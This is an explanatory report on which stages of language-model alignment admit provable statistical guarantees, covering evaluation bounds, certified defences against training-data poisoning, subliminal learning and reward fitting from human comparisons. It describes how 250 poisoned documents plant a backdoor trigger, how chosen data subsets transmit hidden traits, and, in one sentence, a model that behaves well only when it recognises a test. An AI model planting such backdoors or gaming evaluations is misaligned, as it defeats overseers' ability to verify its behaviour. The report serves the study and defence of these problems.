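# Where provable statistical guarantees are achievable in the alignment pipeline and where they stop

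## What does a statistical guarantee say, and what must be assumed?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, most of that effort goes into a sequence of training and testing steps. Developers usually judge each step by experiment, trying methods and keeping those that measurably work. Some steps also allow something stronger, a statistical guarantee. This is a theorem that, under listed assumptions, a named quantity (such as a failure rate or the error of an estimate) stays within a limit with at least a stated probability. These guarantees are much more useful for some steps than for others, because the relevant quantity and the assumptions change from step to step.

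### The stages of alignment

Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and filter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists harmful content, duplicates, private information and dangerous knowledge among the things filtering is meant to remove. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the developers of a recent language model removed near-duplicate passages, not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal data. The model then learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection, which gives it broad knowledge but does not teach it to behave in any particular way.

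*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version of the next three stages, which form the core of alignment training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to prompts and developers train the model to imitate them. Writing ideal answers is slow, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. So in the next stage, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores responses. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response over the other depends on the difference between the two responses' scores.

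Policy optimisation then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. Researchers call the language model a policy here, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The reward model is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, and hard optimisation tends to find responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

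maximise: average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. To compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, divide π's probability for a response by π_ref's probability for it, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref would rarely produce.

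Developers then evaluate the model, build it into a product (often with filters on inputs and outputs), release it and monitor it. Updates after release restart parts of the cycle.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) is a published recipe with eight stages after pre-training, the last of which is learning from human preferences. Beam's developers trained one model for capability and another for safety, then merged them by training a further model to imitate both. A theorem about the safety model would not automatically hold for the merged model.

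### The parts of a guarantee

Every statistical guarantee has four parts: the quantity it bounds, the distribution over which that quantity is defined, the confidence level, and the assumptions. An inequality that Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, proved is about the simplest example that has all of them. Take n independent measurements, each between 0 and 1. Write X̄ for their average and μ for the true mean. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general formula, which in this case reduces to:

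P(μ − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²), for any t > 0

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 conversations at random from last month's logs, and graders find a factual error in 200 of them, or 2%. Setting Hoeffding's bound, exp(−2nt²), to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives a margin of error t of √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012. With 95% confidence, the true error rate in last month's logs is at most about 3.2%.

The bound applies to the share of conversations in which these graders would find an error. If they overlook half of all errors, the bound still holds, but only for the errors they notice. The distribution is last month's conversations, so the bound does not cover next month's. The inequality requires scores with a limited range, which a yes-or-no verdict has automatically, and independent draws, which the developer secures by sampling at random. It requires no other assumptions, even about the shape of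 the distribution, which is why so many other proofs use it.

The margin shrinks inversely with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many conversations, and a margin of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.5 million. Rare failures require methods that give tighter bounds, such as zero-failure testing.

Published safety evaluations often leave some of the four parts unspecified. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers tried to provoke harm, how they scored the responses, what threat they considered and how they sampled, so the rate can change even if the model does not. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes current benchmarks for failing to assign probabilities to real-world hazards. An average over hand-picked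 prompts can't be expected to provide those probabilities, because the prompts were not sampled from a deployment distribution.

### Guarantees about learning

Hoeffding's inequality, as used above, applies to a model that already exists. In training, the data also determine which model is produced. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) set out the form of guarantee that learning theory still uses for this case. Valiant called a class of programs learnable if some algorithm, in a feasible amount of time, finds with probability at least 1 − 1/h a program whose error is at most 1/h. The algorithm must do this for every target program in the class and every distribution of examples. Later work replaces h with two numbers, δ and ε, and calls the guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC, because the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

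Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn holds 10 types in unknown proportions, and we want the types missing from a sample to make up at most 1% of the urn. Valiant's bound for S types is 2h(S + ln h) draws. With S = 10 and h = 100, about 2,900 draws are enough for 99% confidence, whatever the proportions. The bound requires knowing the number of types beforehand; if every marble is different, a small sample reveals very little about the rest. The sample is also most likely to miss rare types, which could include a dangerous type that makes up one marble in 100,000.

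For large models, the number of candidate models is a bigger problem. Nobody knows in advance which model training will produce, so the simplest proof makes Hoeffding's bound hold for all M possible models at once, which widens the margin to √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). A model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. With 100,000 training examples, the margin is about 620. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. Subtler measures of a model's complexity give tighter bounds than this count, but *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) concedes that bounds from the available measures are often still too loose to explain how well modern networks perform on new data.

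Fresh test data avoid the problem. If developers fix the model before they draw the test sample, M is 1 and the model's size doesn't matter, so 10,000 graded conversations give the same margin for a huge neural network as for a ten-line program. This is a large part of why guarantees are firmer for evaluation than for training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use that fact to apply PAC reasoning to alignment. They represent the intended behaviour as a population of separate requirements, each with its own loss function, distribution of examples and pass mark. Developers then test a finished model on a random sample of requirements. For example, if a model passes 600 sampled requirements, each tested on 35 fresh examples, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the model misses the pass mark by more than 0.1, on a loss scale from 0 to 1, for at most 1% of the population. The theorem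 takes the population as given, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open whether those requirements capture what people want.

### Average cases and worst cases

The bounds so far limit an average over some distribution, and a low average can still include rare, disastrous failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of two self-driving models that learn by imitating people. One copies human drivers slightly better on wide, empty roads but handles rare hazards worse. Because hazards are rare, this model can have a lower average loss than the other even though it is far more dangerous.

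A worst-case claim covers every input, such as the claim that no prompt makes the model reveal a customer's records. Random sampling cannot establish this, because any sample leaves nearly all possible prompts untried. The claim needs other support, such as software that never gives the model access to the records. The difference between a worst-case claim and one based on sampling matters most when somebody is looking for failures, because an attacker can deliberately use a prompt that appears only once in a billion ordinary conversations. Valiant's "every distribution" guarantee does not help here, because it still requires the examples used for learning and the cases met later to come from the same distribution.

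### What the confidence level refers to

"95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit" means that the procedure used to calculate the limit gives a true bound at least 95% of the time over repeated samples. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the system is safe. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, show the difference with a deliberately silly procedure. It takes two measurements of a continuous quantity and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The procedure is right half the time, so its confidence level is 50%, yet anyone who looks at a particular result knows for certain whether it is right. Morey and colleagues also quote Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory, on whether the confidence level is the probability that a given interval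 contains the truth: "The answer is obviously in the negative." A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reports this misreading in every population researchers have studied, including people with long experience.

Treating a test's confidence level as the probability that a model is safe can lead to a large error. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 990 of them unsafe, to a test that passes an unsafe model at most 5% of the time. About 50 unsafe models could pass, along with at most 10 safe ones. Most of the certified models would then be unsafe, even though the test worked as designed. Calculating the probability that a model is safe also requires a prior, which is an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the model is to be safe. The test does not supply this estimate.

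### Independent and exchangeable data

Most of these theorems assume that the data are independent and identically distributed, so every case comes from the same distribution and no case carries information about another. Some need only the weaker condition that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Marbles drawn from a jar without replacement, an example in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes what remains. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives another example, which amounts to tossing a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten, without knowing which side. The probability of a sequence of tosses does not depend on their order, but a first head makes a second much more likely.

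Conformal methods set a threshold from past cases to limit the error rate on the next one, and they need only assume that the cases are exchangeable. This is still a demanding assumption because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, exchangeable cases are identically distributed, so their distribution cannot drift over time.

*Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) calls the independence assumption "very limited" and quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's estimate that 97% of statistics and machine learning treats its data as a "bag of exchangeable goodies". *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, concludes that the assumption does not fit web text, which comes from mixed sources and varies in quality. Many analyses of preference training also treat prompts as independent, though one user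 may send 30 related prompts in an evening and a news story may lead thousands of people to ask the same question.

### Three checks

A correct proof settles that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Its use for a given system depends on three further questions.

1. Is the assumption true of real systems? Sometimes developers can make it true, for instance by drawing a test sample with a random number generator. Nobody can do the same for the text of the internet.
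2. Can anyone test it? The record of how a sample was drawn is open to audit. That next year's users will resemble this year's is not something anyone can check until next year.
3. Is the bound informative at real scale? A flawless run on 100 conversations gives, by Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate of at most 12%. That might do for spelling mistakes, and is useless for poisonings.

Kaur lists similar conditions for safety evaluations: enough data, test inputs that represent deployment, and results that generalise beyond the test items. The last is the hardest to check, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gets the same scores as one that behaves well everywhere.

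### A running example

A hypothetical pharmacy chain fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter assistant on 100,000 human comparisons and expects it to handle 10 million conversations a year. The chain wants to be 95% confident that the assistant will give at most one seriously harmful reply per 100,000 conversations, or about 100 a year.

The guarantee limits a rate, so the yearly count would still vary. If conversations were independent and the true rate were exactly at the limit, the count in a typical year would be within about 10 of 100. The distribution is over next year's conversations, which depend on who the customers are and what they type. "Seriously harmful" needs a definition that graders can apply, and it has to include harmful omissions. Telling someone on a blood thinner that ibuprofen is fine would count, and so would failing to send someone who describes an overdose to emergency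 care. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, counts harm by omission for this reason. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM's tests, where up to 24.6% of cases led to recommendations with potential for severe harm.

Those were difficult cases that primary-care doctors refer to specialists, so the figure does not transfer to questions about cough syrup. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) is a closer match because it used questions from patients. Physicians judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot, compared with the chain's target of 0.001%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

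Humans have reviewed calls at something like the necessary scale. For *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, 6,234 nurses and physicians helped evaluate more than 307,000 calls with a patient-facing assistant, about 3% of the number the pharmacy chain expects in a year.

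## Can the filtering of training data be certified?

A developer who filters training data might want to claim that the filter removed nearly all the harmful documents, or that a model trained on the rest will behave well. Checking a random sample of the kept documents can support the first claim to a known precision. The second claim depends on how training turns documents into behaviour, and most theorems about it require training methods quite unlike those used for large language models.

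### Auditing what the filter kept

Suppose a filter keeps a billion documents, and reviewers read 30,000 of them, drawn at random, without finding a harmful one. With 95% confidence, at most about 1 in 10,000 of the kept documents are harmful, which still allows 100,000 harmful documents. This limit is ln 20 divided by the number of documents reviewed, a standard result for tests with no failures.

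If the filter removed a million truly harmful documents, this audit shows that it caught at least about 91% of all the harmful documents in the data, which is good evidence that it removes most of them. The audit is much weaker evidence of safety if safety depends on how many harmful documents remain. Certifying that at most 250 remain would take about 12 million reviews with no harmful document found. At a minute per document, that is 200,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working for a year.

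As with any graded sample, the bound covers only the harmful documents that reviewers notice. If they miss half of the harmful documents they read, the true limit is twice as high. An automated classifier could easily read 12 million documents, but one that resembles the filter will probably miss the same harmful documents the filter missed.

### How many documents does an attack need?

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion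 and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents through the data at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the clean text. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times, for 72 models in all.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Using more training data made almost no difference. Earlier studies had suggested that larger data sets would dilute such attacks, because they described attacks by the percentage of data corrupted. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

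The threshold of 250 documents may not be universal. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a complex one might take more documents to plant. Even so, an audit that can't exclude the presence of 100,000 harmful documents can't rule out an attack of this size. If 250 malicious documents were hidden in the billion, a sample of 30,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

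### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another approach is to accept that some malicious records will get through, and train so that a limited number of them cannot matter. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, did this for classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of k groups, called shards, using only the content of that record.
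2. The developer trains k separate models, one on each shard.
3. Each model votes on the label for a new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing a record changes one shard, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 1,001 models split 700 to 301. If 199 votes switched from the majority to the minority, the tally would be 501 to 500 and the answer would stay the same, but one more switch would reverse it. Any 199 additions or removals are therefore guaranteed to leave the answer unchanged.

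Altering a record can affect two votes, because the new content may move the record to a different shard, so each alteration counts as a removal plus an addition. The same 700 to 301 split therefore withstands only 99 alterations. The limit is 199 again if altered records stay in their original shards, as they do in Levine and Feizi's variant for attackers who can change only labels.

This guarantee has no confidence level because it does not depend on chance. It requires no assumptions about where the data came from, and the developer doesn't need a clean data set to start with. Training must be deterministic, so that the same shard always yields the same model, but developers can arrange that. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors planted through the training data. However, it applies to only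 one input at a time, and it shows only that malicious records did not change the answer, not that the answer is correct.

It also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. Trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's method with 1,200 shards reached 96% accuracy. For half the test images, its classification was correct and certified to withstand 448 additions or removals of training images. On a harder dataset of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50 shards gave 70% accuracy and a median certificate of nine changes. Using 250 shards made both numbers worse, because the individual models became so weak that they rarely agreed. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor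 of the best possible defence.

### Why the vote does not carry over to a large text generator

The proof works because any given record is absent from the training data of most of the voting models. With a single large model trained on all the data, there is only one vote, and a malicious record can affect it.

Splitting pretraining data into 1,001 shards would leave very little for each model. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter models on 260 billion tokens. Each shard of that data would hold about 260 million tokens, which at the same ratio of tokens to parameters is enough for a model of 13 million parameters.

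Text is also harder to vote on than labels. Two models can give the same advice in different words, so votes on whole responses are split among different wordings. Voting on one token at a time avoids this, but a change to an early token alters everything that follows, and the usual certificate for a later token assumes that the earlier ones are fixed.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the method to fine-tuning by training a copy of the same pretrained model on each shard. It distinguishes stability, where an attacker cannot change any token in a response, from validity, where an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity permits harmless rewording. It is easier to certify because the attacker must shift enough votes to make an output that few models chose win, and the algorithm counts how many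 votes that takes.

The largest test used 50,000 examples of choosing a software tool, divided into 500 shards of 100. For the median test case, an attacker would need to make at least 249 changes to the training data to make the system call a wrong tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running its 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

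Certificates for free text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate shards of human preference data and measured how many opening tokens an attacker provably could not alter. Basic voting among the models protected about six tokens on average with one changed record, and less than one with nine. Validity certificates against a given harmful response covered 20 to 25 tokens with one changed record, and eight or nine tokens with nine changed records. Voting did better against a real attack than these worst-case limits suggest, cutting the attack's success rate from 49% to 6% when the researchers manipulated 10% of the preference data.

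The pharmacy chain could divide its 100,000 comparisons into 500 shards of 200 each. Every reply would then require running 500 models, and the service handles 10 million conversations a year. All 500 would also inherit whatever was in the base model, so the certificate would not cover a backdoor planted during pretraining.

### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy offers a different kind of protection. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing personal data, and it works by adding random noise to training so that no single record has much influence. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models:

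P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The probability is over the random noise. The set S might contain every model that responds to a certain trigger. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, bounded the effect of poisoning by applying this guarantee to one changed record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of a model in S by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε).

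With ε = 0.1, 50 malicious records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 148. If training on clean data would produce a model with the backdoor once in a million runs, the attack could raise that to at most once in about 6,700. With 250 records, the factor is about 72 billion, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. In this example, the bound stays below 1 only up to 138 records. Keeping it below 1 for 250 records would require ε below about 0.055, which means more noise and usually a less accurate model.

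A common relaxed version of differential privacy allows a small extra probability with every changed record, and these allowances accumulate. If each is one in a million, the same 50 records could raise the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 650. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on small models, attacks were less effective than the theory permits, so the real protection may be better than the bound.

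The noise limits the influence of good and bad records alike. If only 50 documents describe a rare drug interaction, a model trained with ε = 0.1 can hardly learn it from them, for the same reason that 50 malicious documents can hardly plant a backdoor. This is a serious drawback for a system whose value depends on knowing uncommon facts.

Robust estimation, an older branch of statistics, deals with attackers who corrupt a fixed fraction of the data. In this setting, collecting more data cannot reduce the error below a certain level. Suppose an attacker fabricated 1% of the answers to a survey, and half of all the answers are "yes". The share of genuine answers that are "yes" is about 49.5% if the fabricated answers are all "yes", and about 50.5% if they are all "no". The data look identical in both cases, so any estimate of that share must be off by at least half a percentage point in one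 of them, even with a billion answers.

Theorems about more complicated estimates usually also need assumptions about the clean data. As Levine and Feizi note, many of them limit the average error but not the error on a particular input. They are therefore a poor defence against backdoors, since corrupting 0.00016% of the training data would barely change an average.

### Harmful data that no reviewer would flag

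An audit assumes that someone can recognise a harmful document by reading it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from documents that individually show no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, yet it may start naming cats as its favourite animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that code and written-out reasoning can also carry traits.

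Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. It requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters, or very nearly the same. Suppose the teacher then shifts by a small amount d. Its outputs on the student's training inputs shift by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, moves the student in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own shift is

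dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs at all therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it. The subject of the training data does not enter the calculation, so removing documents about cats doesn't help.

The theorem covers one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets it as a local result, with no guarantee for a long training run or a teacher that has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer runs on a small network with ten outputs for recognising digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised digits with 55% accuracy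 on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Removing the part of each update that pointed towards digit recognition brought accuracy back to about 10%, but this required knowing which trait to block.

In language models the effect is less predictable. Nief and colleagues found that it often disappeared when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) differed between training and testing. In one setup, a trained student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the original prompt and 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. They also found no effect when they updated all of a model's parameters (full fine-tuning) instead of using LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small add-on. Later experiments produced the effect under full fine-tuning with much more data and a tuned learning rate, so the claim in the paper's title that the effect is only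 an artefact of LoRA looks too strong.

The shared starting point suggests avoiding training on the outputs of a model from the same family, but this precaution may not be enough. Most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to transfer traits between different models failed. However, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed on positive sentiment towards targets such as New York City and Ronald Reagan across model families. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a method that selects a subset of an ordinary preference data set so that models trained on it take on a new persona or answer in a language absent from the data. The same subset works on models with different architectures.

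That last result is awkward for filtering because the method writes no malicious text. Its effect comes entirely from choosing which examples to keep, which is also what a filter does. Every document could pass review while the collection as a whole carries the trait. Looking at the whole collection may work better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for an instruction that would make a model's preferences match the data, and it detected sycophancy and misalignment hidden in preference data. This check is useful but gives no bound on what it might miss.

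### Evidence that filtering helps

Filtering can still work well without a certificate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist and can then pass them to a classifier. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, with no apparent loss of general ability.

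The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on about 24,000 relevant documents. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. These figures apply only to the attacks the researchers tried, and they acknowledge that other attacks might work better.

Training twice on about 24,000 documents did not restore a body of technical knowledge, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple response to a trigger. The experiments differ in many ways, but they suggest that how many leftover documents are safe depends heavily on what those documents teach. An audit can put an upper limit on how many remain, but it cannot determine that safe threshold.

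Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. It seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to other studies in which models trained on data with toxic content filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suspect that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it, whereas precise technical facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can remove.

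A version of this problem arises when filtering training data for the pharmacy chain's assistant. Text about lethal doses could help someone cause harm, but an assistant trained without it might not recognise an overdose when a customer describes one.

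## What can human comparisons establish about the reward?

The theorems for fitting a reward model to people's choices are cleaner than those for data filtering, because statisticians have studied paired comparisons since at least the 1950s. The main theorem bounds the error in the fitted reward, but it assumes that a single true reward produced everyone's choices.

### Fitting a reward to choices

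Under the Bradley–Terry model, if r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person chooses response A over response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. The response with the higher reward has a 73% probability if the difference is 1, and 95% if the difference is 3. Developers usually fit the reward by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward function that makes people's actual choices most probable.

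The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change its result. Comparisons can therefore identify only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out. If both replies to a question about an overdose are dangerous, a labeller still has to pick one. The fitted reward reflects only that the chosen reply was the less bad of the two, so an unsafe reply can still have the highest score for its prompt.

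### How large is the error?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed rewards of the form r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ is a list of d known features of the prompt and response, usually taken from the language model just before its final layer, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. With n comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

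‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where θ* is the true list of weights and C does not depend on n or d. The matrix Σ summarises how the features differed within the compared pairs. Written out, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences, averaged over the pairs that people compared.

The bound therefore covers only directions in which the paired replies differ. If the two replies in every pair recommended the same dose, the comparisons would contain no information about how much the dose matters. The weight on dose could then be badly wrong without affecting the left side of the bound, which is one reason choosing the highest-scoring response can fail even when the bound holds.

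Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for typical 7-billion-parameter models. With that many features, the pharmacy chain's 100,000 comparisons, and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.2. An error of that size could turn a true 50–50 preference into a predicted 55–45. Raising the confidence level to 99.9999% would hardly change the error, because nearly all of it comes from the number of features. Halving the error would take 400,000 comparisons.

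The constant C can be large. It includes the factor 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest absolute reward the model allows. This factor is at least 4, so it raises the bound from 0.2 to at least 0.8. If R is 5, the factor is about 150 and the bound is about 30, which is vacuous because no two rewards can differ by more than 10. Reducing the bound to 0.2 would then take about 2.3 billion comparisons.

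The factor is for the worst case, and the real error is probably smaller if most pairs are close in quality. But Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the number of comparisons required grows exponentially with the maximum reward. People choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the rewards differ by 5, and 99.9% of the time when they differ by 7, so it takes a lot of data to tell these cases apart. This matters for safety because labellers will almost always choose a harmless reply over a poisonous one, which shows that the poisonous reply is worse but reveals little about how much worse.

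### Do the assumptions hold?

Zhu and colleagues treat the features as fixed, but acknowledge that in practice developers also train them on the comparisons. A developer can make the assumption true by freezing the language model and training only a final layer, though this would probably reduce accuracy. The formula does not strictly apply to training the whole network, but as a rough illustration, setting d to 7 billion makes the square root about 265.

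Some choice of weights must also reproduce the true reward exactly. If the 4,096 features don't capture whether two medicines interact, no choice of weights can do this, and more data only bring the estimate closer to the best approximation those features allow. Checking predictions on new comparisons can reveal that the features are inadequate, but accurate predictions don't rule this out.

Labels are rarely independent, either. If 50 people label 2,000 pairs each, each person's habits affect 2,000 labels. Suppose any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The standard correction for clustered samples divides n by 1 + 1,999 × 0.05, or about 101, so 100,000 labels carry about as much information as 990 independent ones. As a rough guide, that would raise the 0.2 to about 2.

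### When labellers disagree

The most problematic assumption is that everyone shares one reward. Suppose the pharmacy chain's labellers compare a detailed reply with a cautious one that refers the customer to a pharmacist. Among the labellers, 60% choose the detailed reply nine times in ten, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2 in its favour. The other 40% choose the cautious reply nine times in ten, a difference of −2.2. Overall, the detailed reply wins 58% of the comparisons, so the fitted difference is ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. This implies near-indifference between the replies, although every labeller has a strong preference. It is also lower than the average of their reward differences, which is 0.44. Collecting more data makes the estimate of 0.32 more precise but doesn't correct this mismatch.

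*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the group a labeller belongs to. The paper proves that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average share of wins against the others.

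Borda counts can contradict a majority preference. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Reply B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The fitted reward puts B first, although most labellers prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first, so adding a reply that every labeller ranks below B reverses the order of A and B.

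Following the majority can also be wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US. If including the information leaves 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% ten units better off, the average benefit rises by 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also found that the fitted ranking is generally correct if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

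They tested this on a public data set in which half the labels reflect helpfulness and half reflect harmlessness, with no information given to the reward model about which were which. Given pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to defeat safety training, the model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model fitted only to the harmlessness labels. The rate fell to 13% when they estimated a range of possible scores for each response and ranked responses by a value near the bottom of that range. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

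### How much can this cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit a developer can lose in this way. In their model, each person has their own utility for each response, between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))). A larger β makes choices more consistent. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

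(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. The limit is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5.

The proof uses a population whose choices look like coin tosses. In an example with β = 5, 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one particular reply and 0 from the rest, while the other 80% get 0 from that reply and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority choose their favourite 99% of the time. The majority have a weaker preference, so they choose against that reply only 62% of the time. These effects cancel, and every reply wins about half its comparisons. Nothing in the data distinguishes the minority's favourite from the other replies, even though its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

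When β is large, fitting a single reward can lead to distortion about twice this limit. The distortion can grow exponentially with β if the policy must also stay close to a reference policy. The example of exponential growth requires labellers to compare responses that the reference policy rarely produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses are drawn from the reference policy itself. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit without fitting a reward. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons.

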